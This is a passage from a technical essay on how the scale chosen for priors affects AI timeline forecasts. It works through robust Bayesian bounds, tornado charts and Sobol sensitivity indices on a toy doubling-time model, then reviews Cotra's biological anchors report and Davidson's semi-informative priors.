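Take the measurement used for the reruns, a doubling time of 6 months with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale. Scale the likelihood so that it equals 1 at 6 months. Its average under the log-uniform prior is then m = 0.531, and the base posterior probability of arrival within 3 years is P₀ = 0.162. The best-fitting value for which the milestone arrives in time is D = 4.5 months, with s₁ = 0.631. Outside the event the best fit is 6 months itself, with s₂ = 1. With ε = 0.2 the formulas give

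upper bound = (0.0687 + 0.1263) / (0.4249 + 0.1263) = 35%

lower bound = 0.0687 / (0.4249 + 0.2) = 11%.

The range widened from 20 percentage points before the measurement to 24 after it. The contamination started with 20% of the probability, but its share rises to 32% when it is a spike at 6 months, because that spike fits the measurement much better than the spread-out base does.

A better measurement eventually narrows the range in percentage points. At a standard error of 0.15 the bounds are 1.4% and 15%, and at 0.1 the upper bound is 2.4%. But the ratio of the upper bound to the lower one grows from 1.9 before any data to 3.2 at a standard error of 0.3 and more than 10 at 0.15. Pericchi adds that classes built around a base prior give wider bounds when the data conflict with that prior. Sivaganesan's examples show this even though he restricts the contamination. They use a bell-shaped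 base prior centred on 0 and ε = 0.1. When the observation was 1, the region to which the base prior gave 95% had a probability between 94.5% and 95.1%. When the observation was 3, which conflicts more with the prior, the range was 86.1% to 96.3%.

### What other classes assume

The contamination class includes priors with spikes, which few forecasters would defend. Someone who has talked to colleagues about doubling times, for example, does not believe there is a 20% chance that the doubling time is exactly 4.5 months. Statisticians have therefore restricted the class with conditions that each correspond to something a forecaster might claim to know.

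**Fixed percentiles.** The forecaster trusts a few stated probabilities and nothing else about the prior's shape. Suppose the contamination must keep the median at 6 months. The upper bound after the measurement falls from 35% to 27%, because half of the contamination now has to lie above 6 months, where it cannot make early arrival more likely. The lower bound remains 11%. Suppose instead that the contamination must keep the probability of D below 4.5 months at 29%. Before the measurement, every prior in the class then gives the same chance of arrival within 3 years. After it, the chance ranges from 13% to 22%, because the measurement's effect depends on how each prior spreads its 29%. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

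Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, used the method to decide which percentile to ask an expert for next. In their example, an unknown quantity has a bell-shaped prior with stated quartiles, ε is 0.2, and the question is whether the quantity is below zero. For an observation of 0, the posterior probability varied by 21 percentage points across the class. Uncertainty about the prior's shape between the quartiles alone accounted for 17 points, and uncertainty about each tail alone accounted for 3. Specifying one more percentile, at zero, cut the range to 9 points. For an observation of 1, no number of extra percentiles in the tails would have reduced the range. Moreno and colleagues also argue that experts are usually surer of the body of a prior than of its tails, and suggest letting ε grow from about 0.1 in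 the middle to 0.4 at the edges.

**A single peak.** Sivaganesan requires the contaminated prior to have one peak, in the same place as the base prior's. In his example, taken from Berger, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test, the prior for the child's true ability is centred on 100, and ε is 0.1. If the contamination must also keep the median at 100, the probability that true ability exceeds 100 is between 89% and 91%. Without the peak and median conditions, the formulas above give 82% to 92%, where the 82% comes from contamination concentrated at exactly 100.

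In the toy model, fixing the location of the peak narrows the bounds more than requiring a single peak. The log-uniform prior is flat on the log scale, so adding a spike anywhere leaves a single peak, and the bounds stay at 11% and 35%. If the peak has to be at 6 months, the upper bound drops to 19%. The lower bound barely moves, because a spike at 6 months is still allowed. Sivaganesan caps the height of the peak to prevent such spikes and finds that the cap makes little difference. In the toy model, a cap at twice the base density raises the lower bound from 11.0% to 11.1%.

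This condition brings the scale problem back. A prior can have its only peak at 6 months when drawn over the logarithm of D and be highest at 3 months when drawn over D, because converting the density from log D to D divides it by D. The unrestricted contamination class and the fixed-percentile class do not have this problem once someone has chosen the base, since changing the scale does not spread out a spike or move a percentile to a different value of D.

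**Bounded density ratios.** DeRoberts and Hartigan proposed a class of priors that lie between a lower and an upper measure. If the upper measure is k times the lower one, and the lower one is the base prior, the class contains every prior whose density relative to the base varies by at most a factor of k across the range. A forecaster who adopts it claims that no part of the range is overweighted by more than k compared with any other part, which excludes spikes altogether. The bounds for an event with base probability P are

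kP / (kP + 1 − P) and P / (P + k(1 − P)).

The lowest and highest odds are the base odds divided and multiplied by k. Bayes' rule multiplies both measures by the same likelihood, so the formulas still hold after any amount of data, with P now the posterior probability under the base. The highest odds are therefore always k² times the lowest, and the relative widening of the contamination class cannot happen here. DeRoberts and Hartigan showed that under weak conditions the bounds converge on the truth as data accumulate.

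Both flat priors belong to this class if k = 4, since each density varies fourfold relative to the log-uniform one. If k = 2, neither does, but the bounds before the measurement are still 17% and 45%, nearly the same range as the three reruns gave.

| Class of priors, log-uniform base | Chance within 3 years, before the measurement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Three reruns, for comparison | 17% to 44% | 10% to 24% |
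| ε = 0.2, any contamination | 23% to 43% | 11% to 35% |
| ε = 0.2, median kept at 6 months | 23% to 33% | 11% to 27% |
| ε = 0.2, chance of D below 4.5 months kept | 29% | 13% to 22% |
| ε = 0.2, one peak, at 6 months on the log scale | 23% to 35% | 11% to 19% |
| ε = 0.54, any contamination | 14% to 67% | 5% to 65% |
| Density ratio up to 2 | 17% to 45% | 9% to 28% |
| Density ratio up to 4 | 9% to 62% | 5% to 44% |

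The classes with ε = 0.54 and k = 4 are each just large enough to contain both flat priors, but they give much wider ranges than the flat priors do. They also contain many priors that nobody proposed. Bonhomme's *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"* (2019) warns economists that a worst case over a large class may be uninformative, which is a problem when the prior was used because the data alone were not informative enough.

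One response is to measure distance from the base differently. Giacomini and colleagues describe classes that contain every prior within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of a benchmark. This divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, so a large discrepancy in a small region adds little to it, but a spike is infinitely far from a smooth base. In the toy model before the measurement, the smallest such class that contains both flat priors has a divergence limit of 0.076 and gives a range of 13% to 48%. Its upper bound is 19 points lower than that of the contamination class.

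### Are the bounds too unstable to use?

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that bounds can widen until they exclude nothing. They accept that Bayesian answers are stable in simple settings. For example, if a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, there is a 91% chance that it is the unfair one. Small mistakes about the number of coins, or about how fair the others are, hardly change this. They claim that the stability disappears when the data are continuous quantities and the analyst can specify only finitely many facts about the distribution that generated them.

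Their first theorem lets the model vary as well as the prior. The analyst's model gives the probability of each observation for each value of the unknown, and a second model counts as close if no event's probability differs by more than some small α. A continuous model gives almost no probability to a tiny interval around the exact values observed, so one can delete that probability for any chosen values of the unknown and stay within α of the original model. The observed data then seem to favor whichever values were left unchanged. Owhadi and colleagues prove that for every α above zero, if the data are recorded finely enough, the posterior bounds are at least as wide as the whole range the original prior allowed, and more data do not narrow them.

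Their second result concerns classes of priors that share a few stated features, and the toy model can reproduce a small version of it. Suppose the forecaster knows only that D is between 3 and 12 months with a median of 6. Before any measurement, the chance of arrival within 3 years can be anything from 0% to 50%. After the toy measurement, the range is 0% to 90%. If the standard error is 0.15 instead of 0.3, the top of the range passes 99.9%, although the measurement is now stronger evidence for a doubling time longer than 4.5 months. The top of the range comes from a prior that puts half its probability at exactly 4.5 months and half at exactly 12. Neither value fits the measurement well, but 12 months fits so much worse that nearly all the probability moves to 4.5.

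No forecaster holds that prior, and Christian Hennig made the general point in a comment on a follow-up blog post by Owhadi and Scovel, also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. He wrote that Bayesians could answer that there are bad priors near the ones they like, and that they will avoid them because they look silly. He also asked whether requiring smooth or single-peaked priors would solve the problem. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood is robust if the unknown has a bounded range and the model is correct. But they replied that when the model is wrong, even a smooth prior can be fragile. They see the worst priors as marking directions in which Bayes' rule is unstable, not as isolated curiosities.

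The two sides mean different things by a "close" prior. In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2019) keeps the likelihood fixed and measures the distance between two priors by the largest difference in the probability they give any event. He proves that, if the likelihood is at most 1, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors, where Z is the average likelihood under the base prior. The toy measurement has Z = 0.531, so the multiplier is 3.8. All priors in the class with ε = 0.2 are within 0.2 of the log-uniform prior, so the theorem limits the shift in any posterior probability to 75 percentage points. The true maximum is 32 points, so the theorem gives a guarantee, though a loose one.

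Sprungk's multiplier rises as measurements become more precise, reaching 7.4 at a standard error of 0.15, and he concludes that better data make inference more sensitive to the prior. The usual argument that data outweigh the prior assumes that the prior gives some probability to values near the truth. Another prior can be very close to that one by Sprungk's measure and still give those values no probability.

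For a forecaster, this favours density-ratio classes, or contamination with a shape condition, over classes that fix one or two percentiles and otherwise admit any prior. Coarse data also help. Owhadi and Scovel concede that sufficiently coarse rounding restores robustness, though the exact answer can then never be learned. An input like a doubling time has one dimension, a firmly bounded range and a few noisy measurements, which is far from the limit in which their theorems apply.

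### Global bounds and local derivatives

The bounds so far are global, since they search a whole class. A local analysis asks how fast the answer changes when the prior moves a little away from the base. For a spike at the value D, the rate of change of the posterior probability as ε rises from zero is

f(D) × (1 − P₀) / m if the milestone arrives in time at D, and −f(D) × P₀ / m if it does not,

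where f(D) is the likelihood. After the toy measurement, the largest upward rate is 1.00, at 4.5 months, and the largest downward rate is 0.30, at 6 months. Each percentage point of contamination can therefore add 1 point to the 16% or take 0.3 points away. Extending those slopes to ε = 0.2 gives a range of 10% to 36%, close to the exact 11% to 35%. At ε = 0.54 the straight line gives 70% at the top instead of 65%, and a negative probability at the bottom.

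Derivatives take little computation and rank sources of doubt well. In Moreno and colleagues' example, they picked out the same region of the prior as the full ranges did. Kadane and Srinivasan show that derivatives can also serve for global analysis in smooth problems. But a single derivative is hard to interpret, and Moreno and colleagues use theirs only for comparison. Giacomini and colleagues prefer global bounds partly because a reader can understand "between 11% and 35%" without knowing what distance between priors the analyst had in mind.

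### What a Monte Carlo forecaster would need

Most of these bounds take little computing. If the model does not update on data, a Monte Carlo run gives P₀, the share of draws in which the milestone arrives in time, and the contamination bounds follow from P₀ by arithmetic. With ε = 0.2, the bounds on the median date are the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the saved results, or 3.4 and 4.8 years in the toy model. A density ratio of up to 2 gives the 33rd and 67th percentiles, or 3.2 and 5.0 years.

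These easily computed bounds are crude because they let the contamination affect every input together. The contamination can put all eight inputs at their fastest values, so the upper bound is the same for every model in which an early arrival is possible. Contaminating one input at a time is more informative. The forecaster fixes that input at each value on a grid, runs the model with the others drawn as usual, and records the share of runs that reach the milestone. The largest and smallest shares then replace 1 and 0 in the bounds. Suppose the toy milestone were equally likely to be 8 or 16 doublings away. Contaminating the joint prior by 20% would put the chance of arrival within 3 years between 12% and 32%. Contaminating only the doubling time would put it between 12% and 22%, since 16 doublings take more than 3 years even at 3 months each.

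For density-ratio bounds, the forecaster can reweight the saved runs, as for a rerun on another scale. To find the highest probability of an event, the forecaster multiplies the weight of every run in which it happens by k and leaves the other weights unchanged. To find the highest average of some output, the forecaster sorts the runs by that output, gives weight k to those above a cut-off and weight 1 to the rest, and tries every cut-off. Geweke and Petrella (1995), in *Prior Density Ratio Class Robustness in Econometrics*, give a general method of this kind that works on the output of an existing posterior simulation. In the two economic models they used it on, the usual large-sample approximation could be a poor guide to the exact bounds. Reweighting loses a modest amount of precision. In the toy model with k = 4, 10,000 reweighted runs are about as precise as 6,500 fresh ones.

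Once data are used, contamination bounds depend on the highest likelihood inside the event and the highest outside it, and the saved runs may have missed either point. A fine grid will find both when there is one input, but with eight inputs, 10,000 random draws leave large gaps. The best-fitting run among them can have a much lower likelihood than the true peak, which makes the bounds too narrow. The forecaster then needs a numerical optimiser that starts from several of the best saved runs and runs the model at each step. Fixed percentiles require one such search in each interval between the stated points, and shape conditions usually reduce to a search over the ends of one or two intervals. Sivaganesan showed that the prior giving the highest probability of an interval is the base prior, scaled down, except on one stretch where it is flat.

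## What do tornado charts and sensitivity indices show, and what do they hide?

Reruns and bounds show how much one input's prior can change a forecast. A forecaster with eight uncertain inputs also wants to know which matter most, and usually uses a tornado chart or sensitivity indices to find out. Both methods take the priors as given, so neither shows by itself how a different scale would change the forecast.

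### How a tornado chart is built

The forecaster picks a low and a high value for each input, often its 10th and 90th percentiles, and a central value, usually its median. One run with every input at its central value gives the chart's centre line. For each input in turn, the forecaster then runs the model once with that input at its low value and once at its high value, keeping all the others at their central values. The two results are the ends of that input's bar.

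Analysts normally draw a tornado chart's bars horizontally with the widest at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape, according to *Tornado charts* in the manual for the modelling program Analytica. The manual for another program, GoldSim's *Sensitivity Analysis*, shows the low and high ends in different colours, so readers can see whether raising an input raises or lowers the result. Health economists use these charts to show how a treatment's cost-effectiveness changes as each assumption varies, according to the York Health Economics Consortium's glossary entry *Tornado diagram* (2016). Some developers of AI forecasting models publish them too.

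The method is cheap. A model with k inputs needs 2k + 1 runs, so eight inputs need 17.

*Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024), a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes a variant that divides the change in the output by the change in the input. This gives a slope, such as years of delay per extra month of doubling time. The bars in a tornado chart can be compared because they are all in the units of the output, but slopes for inputs in different units can't be.

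### Why the chart misses the choice of scale

In the toy model, with the milestone 8 doublings away, the bar for the doubling time D runs from 2.6 to 7.4 years if D is uniform, from 2.3 to 7.0 if it is log-uniform, and from 2.2 to 6.2 if doublings per year are uniform. The three bars look much alike, but the median forecast falls from 5.0 to 4.0 to 3.2 years.

Each bar correctly shows how the arrival date would change if D turned out to be low or high, and a fourfold range gives a long bar on any scale. But a published forecast normally comes with one chart, and a reader cannot see from it that another reasonable scale would put the centre line almost two years earlier.

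Many forecasters choose the low and high values directly, and then the bars are the same on every scale, though the centre line can still move. If they choose the limits of 3 and 12 months, the bar runs from 2 to 8 years whichever scale is used. The same happens if an expert states the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The forecaster can fix this by adding a bar for the scale itself, keeping the range of D fixed, taking the median of D under each scale, and plotting the results. In the toy model this bar runs from 3.2 to 5.0 years, with a mark at 4.0 for the log-uniform prior. It is shorter than the bar for D, but it adds information because the forecast's spread already includes the uncertainty about D. The spread does not include the effect of changing the scale, which would shift the whole spread.

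If the number of doublings, N, is also uncertain, with a log-uniform prior from 4 to 16, its median is still 8. But a run with both inputs at their medians no longer gives the median forecast, except under the log-uniform prior for D. The full Monte Carlo medians are 4.7, 4.0 and 3.4 years, so the bar for the scale should run from 3.4 to 4.7. If the chart showed the chance of arrival within 3 years instead, that bar would run from 22% to 42%.

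N also needs a scale bar. A prior that is flat between 4 and 16 doublings has a median of 10, which moves the arrival time from 5.0 to 6.3 years if D stays at 7.5 months.

A forecaster can vary the scale of a prior, much as Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) varied input distributions in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. They tested eight formulas for estimating sensitivity indices. So that the results would not depend on one test design, they drew the input distribution, sample size, number of inputs and test function at random. Of the eight options for the distribution, one made every input uniform, six gave all inputs the same non-uniform shape, and one assigned shapes to inputs at random.

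### The case against moving one input at a time

A tornado chart varies one input at a time. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, call this approach the most popular practice in the literature and offer a geometric proof that it is inefficient.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain why moving one input at a time tests so little of the input space. Every combination of three inputs can be treated as a point in a cube, with the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never a corner, so every point tested lies on or inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere takes up about half of the cube's volume. The equivalent share is 1.6% with eight inputs, the number in METR's simple timelines model, and 0.25% with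 ten. The method covers even less than these shares, because it tests only points on a cross of lines inside the sphere.

Even with only two inputs, a tornado chart of the toy model misses combinations of extreme values. Suppose each bar covers the full range of its input, with a flat distribution over the doubling time D. The bar for N runs from 2.5 to 10 years and the bar for D from 2 to 8, so the chart covers 2 to 10 years, but the model can produce anything from 1 to 16. The milestone arrives before 2 years in about 7% of Monte Carlo runs and after 10 in 9%, so about one run in six falls outside the chart's range. The early runs combine a short doubling time with a near milestone, and a government would most want to hear about those.

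How much harm this does depends on the model. Saltelli and colleagues exempt models proven to be linear, in which the effect of moving two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. The toy model becomes linear when its variables are put in logarithms, since log T is log N plus log D (apart from a constant for the units). On a logarithmic axis, the two bars are therefore enough to work out the corners. Few AI forecasting models are this simple, and a forecaster has to move several inputs together to find out whether one is.

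Venton and Wright put the share of papers that used one-at-a-time methods at 34%, citing a published version of the survey by Saltelli and colleagues. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modellers keep using these methods. A model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once, modellers trust their central case and don't like to go far from it, and the result is easy to interpret because only one input has changed. They also suggest, following the economist Edward Leamer, that moving all the inputs together may give an inconveniently wide range of answers.

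### How Sobol indices work

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, let all the inputs vary together and then divide up the variance of the output. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The formula averages the output over all the other inputs at each value of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. Learning the true value of Xᵢ would remove, on average, that share of the variance. Analysts use the index to decide which input to study next.

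The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every input except Xᵢ were known. If it is near zero, the analyst can fix Xᵢ at any value in its range while barely changing the result. Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the variance among them.

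Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, break sensitivity analysis into three steps: define a probability distribution for the inputs, run the model on samples from it, and compute statistics from the results. They note that most research has dealt with the last two steps and assumed that the user has done the first. For AI forecasts, the first step includes choosing a scale for the uncertain inputs.

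Analysts usually estimate the indices from two tables of random draws, A and B, each with M rows and one column per input. For each input, they make a copy of A and replace that input's column with the one from B. Running the model on every row of every table takes (k + 2)M runs for k inputs, so eight inputs with M = 1,000 need 10,000 runs, compared with 17 for the tornado chart. To estimate an input's total index, STᵢ, they take the difference in output between each row of A and the same row after the swap, then divide half the average squared difference by the variance of the output. Puy and colleagues found this formula, due to Jansen, among the most accurate of the eight they tested.

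Venton and Wright recommend plotting each index against the sample size to see whether it has settled. In a heart model with 14 inputs, the indices looked reasonably stable above about 700 samples. They also suggest adding a dummy input that has no effect on the model, since any nonzero index for it must come from sampling error.

### How the ranking flips

The toy model can be solved without simulation. Let a be the variance of N divided by the square of its mean, and let b be the same ratio for D. Because T is the product of two independent inputs, its variance is proportional to a + b + ab. The first-order indices are a / (a + b + ab) for N and b / (a + b + ab) for D, and the interaction accounts for the remaining ab / (a + b + ab).

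With N log-uniform from 4 to 16, a = 0.155. If D is uniform in months, its mean is 7.5 and its variance is 6.75, so b = 0.120 and N matters more. If the number of doublings per year is uniform instead, most values of D are short and a few are long, so b rises to 0.171 and D matters more.

| Prior on D | Bar for N, in years | Bar for D, in years | Index of N | Index of D | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
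| Flat in doubling time | 2.9 to 8.7 | 2.6 to 7.4 | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Log-uniform | 2.3 to 7.0 | 2.3 to 7.0 | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Flat in doublings per year | 1.8 to 5.6 | 2.2 to 6.2 | 44% | 48% | 8% |

The ranking by total index also reverses, from 59% for N and 47% for D under the first prior to 52% for N and 56% for D under the last. The tornado chart reverses too. The bar for N is 5.8 years long and the bar for D is 4.8 when the prior on D is flat in months, but they are 3.7 and 4.0 years long when it is flat in the rate. A funder choosing between better measurements of the doubling time and better evidence about how far away the milestone is would therefore get opposite advice depending on the forecaster's choice of scale, although the percentages are close enough that following the wrong ranking would do little harm here.

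The changes can be much larger in bigger models. Hart and Gremaud's second paper of that year, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, studies a model of a pollutant spreading through a fluid, with nine uncertain inputs. Each input had a uniform prior reaching 30% either side of a best estimate. The pollution source's strength was the most important input. Hart and Gremaud then looked for the changes in the nine priors that would lower its total index the most, while limiting how far each density could move relative to its starting value, much as a density-ratio class does. Under the changed priors, source strength fell to fifth most important. The method reweights the saved model runs, so it needs no new ones.

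Three of the nine inputs had little influence under the original priors and all of the changed ones. A list of unimportant inputs can therefore be more stable than the ranking of the important ones, although the check covers only moderate changes to the priors.

Some analysts consider this dependence on the priors a virtue. Saltelli and colleagues require a good sensitivity measure to reflect an input's range and the shape of its distribution. An input whose value is nearly certain is not a major source of uncertainty, even if the model responds strongly to it. Venton and Wright ask whether sensitivity should be a property of the model alone, and conclude that the answer depends on what the analysis is for. Someone checking a model that must handle any material from nylon to tungsten carbide can treat all stiffnesses in that range as equally likely, but someone testing one batch of steel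 should use the distribution for that batch.

A list of the "most important inputs" to an AI forecast therefore depends on both the model and the priors. Without the scale of each prior, a reader can't tell whether the top input ranks first because the model is sensitive to it or because of the scale the forecaster chose for its prior, such as months.

### The scale of the output matters too

Taking the logarithm of T removes the interaction term, because the logarithms of N and D add. The index is then 52% for N and 48% for D. These values are exactly the same whether the prior is flat on D or on the rate, because the two priors give log D mirror-image distributions with the same variance. The ranking no longer depends on which of these priors is used, but the indices also no longer reflect a change of scale that moves the median forecast by more than a year.

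The ranking of inputs changes again if the forecaster's headline result is a probability. For example, the output could be 1 if the milestone arrives within 3 years and 0 otherwise.

| Prior on D | Index of N | Index of D | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in doubling time | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Log-uniform | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Flat in doublings per year | 40% | 27% | 33% |

Here the flip is in the opposite direction. If D is uniform in months, short doubling times are rare, so an early arrival depends mostly on drawing one. They are common if the rate is uniform instead, and the distance to the milestone then more often determines whether arrival is early. The interactions are also much larger, because an early arrival usually requires both a short doubling time and a short distance.

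Treating the choice of scale as a third input, as Puy and colleagues did with their distributions, doesn't fully solve the problem. If each run picks one of the three scales for D with equal probability, the scale's first-order index for the arrival time is only about 4%, which an analyst would probably call minor. Yet the same choice moves the chance of arrival within 3 years from 22% to 42%. The variance of T comes mostly from the wide range that D and N have on any scale, and a shift in the centre adds little to it. To show the effect of the scale, the extra bar on a tornado chart is more informative than an index.

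If a forecaster's prior for the rate of progress extends down to zero and is flat near it, the arrival time has infinite variance and its Sobol indices do not exist. A Monte Carlo program will still print estimates of them, but these will jump around as the sample grows. The logarithm of the arrival time has finite variance, so its indices remain usable.

Venton and Wright describe alternatives that compare whole distributions. The PAWN index, for example, is based on the largest gap between the output's cumulative distributions with and without an input fixed. This gap is calculated for many values of the input, and the index is a summary of the results, such as the median. It is the same for T and log T, because rescaling the output doesn't change its cumulative probabilities. It still depends on the priors on the inputs.

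### Plotting the forecast against one input

A third kind of display avoids part of the difficulty. The forecaster fixes one input at a series of values, samples all the others from their priors at each value, and plots the median output. With ten values for each of eight inputs and 1,000 samples at each value, this takes 80,000 runs. The forecaster can get a rougher version without new runs by sorting the saved runs of an ordinary Monte Carlo forecast into bins by the value of the input.

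In the toy model, with N sampled, the plot for D is a straight line from 2 years at a doubling time of 3 months to 8 years at 12 months. The line is the same for all three priors on D because the forecaster sets D by hand instead of sampling it. A second curve can show the chance of arrival within 3 years, which is 79% at a doubling time of 3 months, 50% at 4.5, 29% at 6, and zero from 9 months upwards. A reader who disagrees with the forecaster's prior can average this curve under another one. Averaging evenly over months gives 22%, and averaging evenly over doublings per year gives 42%. Medians can't be averaged this way, so the probability curve is more useful to publish.

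The plot doesn't show how likely each value of D is, and readers may infer this from how the axis is drawn. Doubling times from 3 to 4.5 months take up a sixth of an axis marked in months, but 44% of one marked in doublings per year. Marking the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of D under each scale along the axis would show where the priors differ. The curve also depends on the priors of the sampled inputs. For example, if N were flat between 4 and 16 instead of log-uniform, the median arrival time would be 25% later at every doubling time.

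## How did compute-based and takeoff models report their sensitivity?

Since 2020, developers of AI forecasting models have rerun forecasts with faster and slower inputs, ranked the inputs by importance, and put interactive versions online for readers who disagree. They have rarely kept an input's range fixed and changed only its scale. The closest they have come is a 2021 report that shows results side by side for three ways of counting research effort.

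### The biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when companies could afford enough computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI capable enough to change society profoundly. She measured computation in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and used six hypotheses about how many FLOP the training would take. Three assumed scaled-up 2020 neural networks, and the other three used a human lifetime of learning, the human genome and the whole of evolution as reference points. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of her probability over these hypotheses and left 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

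For the neural-network hypotheses, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per second of thinking at human speed. H is the horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it gets one piece of useful feedback on its performance. K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, which grows with P, the number of adjustable values in the model.

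Cotra expressed her uncertainty in orders of magnitude, which suits quantities that multiply.

The choice of scale strongly affects the prior over horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible. If "several" means three, a uniform prior over that range gives 97% probability to horizons longer than a month, while a log-uniform prior gives them 20%. Her median training requirement ranged from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to about 10^38 for long ones.

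Alongside her best guess, Cotra published an aggressive and a conservative version of the forecast, and a template spreadsheet for readers with other views. In their summary of the model, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute treat the most aggressive and most conservative estimates as a 90% confidence interval for the median. That interval expresses uncertainty about the median itself, so it is closer to a set of bounds than to the spread of a single Monte Carlo run. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called the method the best available for a best guess, and pointed sceptical readers to a follow-up that presents it as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

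The forecast from Cotra's model centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median estimate. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040.

The main error was in an input that had no distribution. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but measurements for 2020 to 2025 put the gain at about 200%. Together with smaller errors elsewhere, this meant that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7x a year instead of the assumed 3.6x. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year and about 12 years at 10.7x.

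Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that she relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time because she thought narrow tasks with clear benchmarks probably improve faster than a transformative one would. Her 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, and the measured 200% a year corresponds to less than 8 months.

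Astral Codex Ten's retrospective says Cotra did a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", because she discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers tools to vary them. It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who called the model overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one. A formal sensitivity analysis of the published model would not have shown how much those inputs mattered, since an input fixed at one value has a Sobol index of zero.

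The wider evidence that Cotra cited put halving times between 13 and 36 months. With 13 months in place of her estimate, the twelve orders of magnitude take about 17 years instead of 22, so a tornado chart would have shown that the input mattered. But neither a distribution over that range nor a change of scale within it would have fixed the problem, because the true value lay outside the range.

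The anchors, which attracted most of the criticism, mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out in the average. But the short and long horizons differ by seven orders of magnitude, which is nearly 13 years of growth at the rate the model assumed.

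### Counting research effort in three ways

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI is to human abilities. He asked what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into it since 1956 and that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human.

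His model treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses four inputs: what counts as a trial, when the trials began, the chance that the first one succeeds, and a number that sets how fast failures lower that chance. Davidson calls the last input the number of virtual successes and usually sets it to 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance of success within the next m trials is then

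m / (N + n + m − 1).

A flat prior on the chance of success corresponds to N = 2 and gives Laplace's rule of succession. Counting each year from 1956 as a trial gives n = 64 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 give m = 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or 20%.

Davidson rejects that answer partly because it depends on how one divides up time. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 99% chance of arriving within the first ten years if a trial lasts one month, 91% if it lasts one year and 83% if it lasts two years. A uniform prior on the chance of success per month implies a non-uniform prior on the chance per year. Davidson instead states a probability for a fixed period, such as 10% for the first 20 years, and derives the first-trial probability from it, so the length of a trial hardly matters. Fixing a percentile of an input's prior reduces the effect of scale in the same way.

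More substantial changes to the definition of a trial still matter. Davidson also defined a trial as a percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI and, separately, in the computation used to develop the largest systems. His framework spreads probability fairly evenly over trials, so the definition of a trial sets the scale for that spread. He reported the probability of AGI by 2036 under each definition.

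| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with trials starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The rows differ because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computation to grow quickly, which puts many more trials in the years before 2036. In the central column, changing the definition of a trial changes the estimate almost fourfold. Davidson considers the first-trial probability the most important input, and moving it from low to high changes the estimate in the top row about ninefold.

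His headline estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For the central estimate, he starts with 30% weight on each definition and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. Applying the 30% weights to the table's central column without that adjustment gives 8.1%. He gives the computation definition no weight in the low estimate and 40% in the high one. The range therefore combines disagreement about scale, the first-trial probability and the start date, and readers can separate these only by using the table.

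Davidson didn't do the same for the first-trial probability. With a trial as one calendar year, he favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, which is close to the middle of the range on a log scale. The middle is about 1/182 on a probability scale and 1/550 on a scale of years until success. With trials starting in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.1% for 1/182, 4.2% for 1/300 and 2.5% for 1/550. All three scales are fair by the rule that someone must reason on them, because Davidson moves between yearly chances and completion times. For example, one of his reference classes is a list of 11 ambitious technologies with a median completion time of 75 years.

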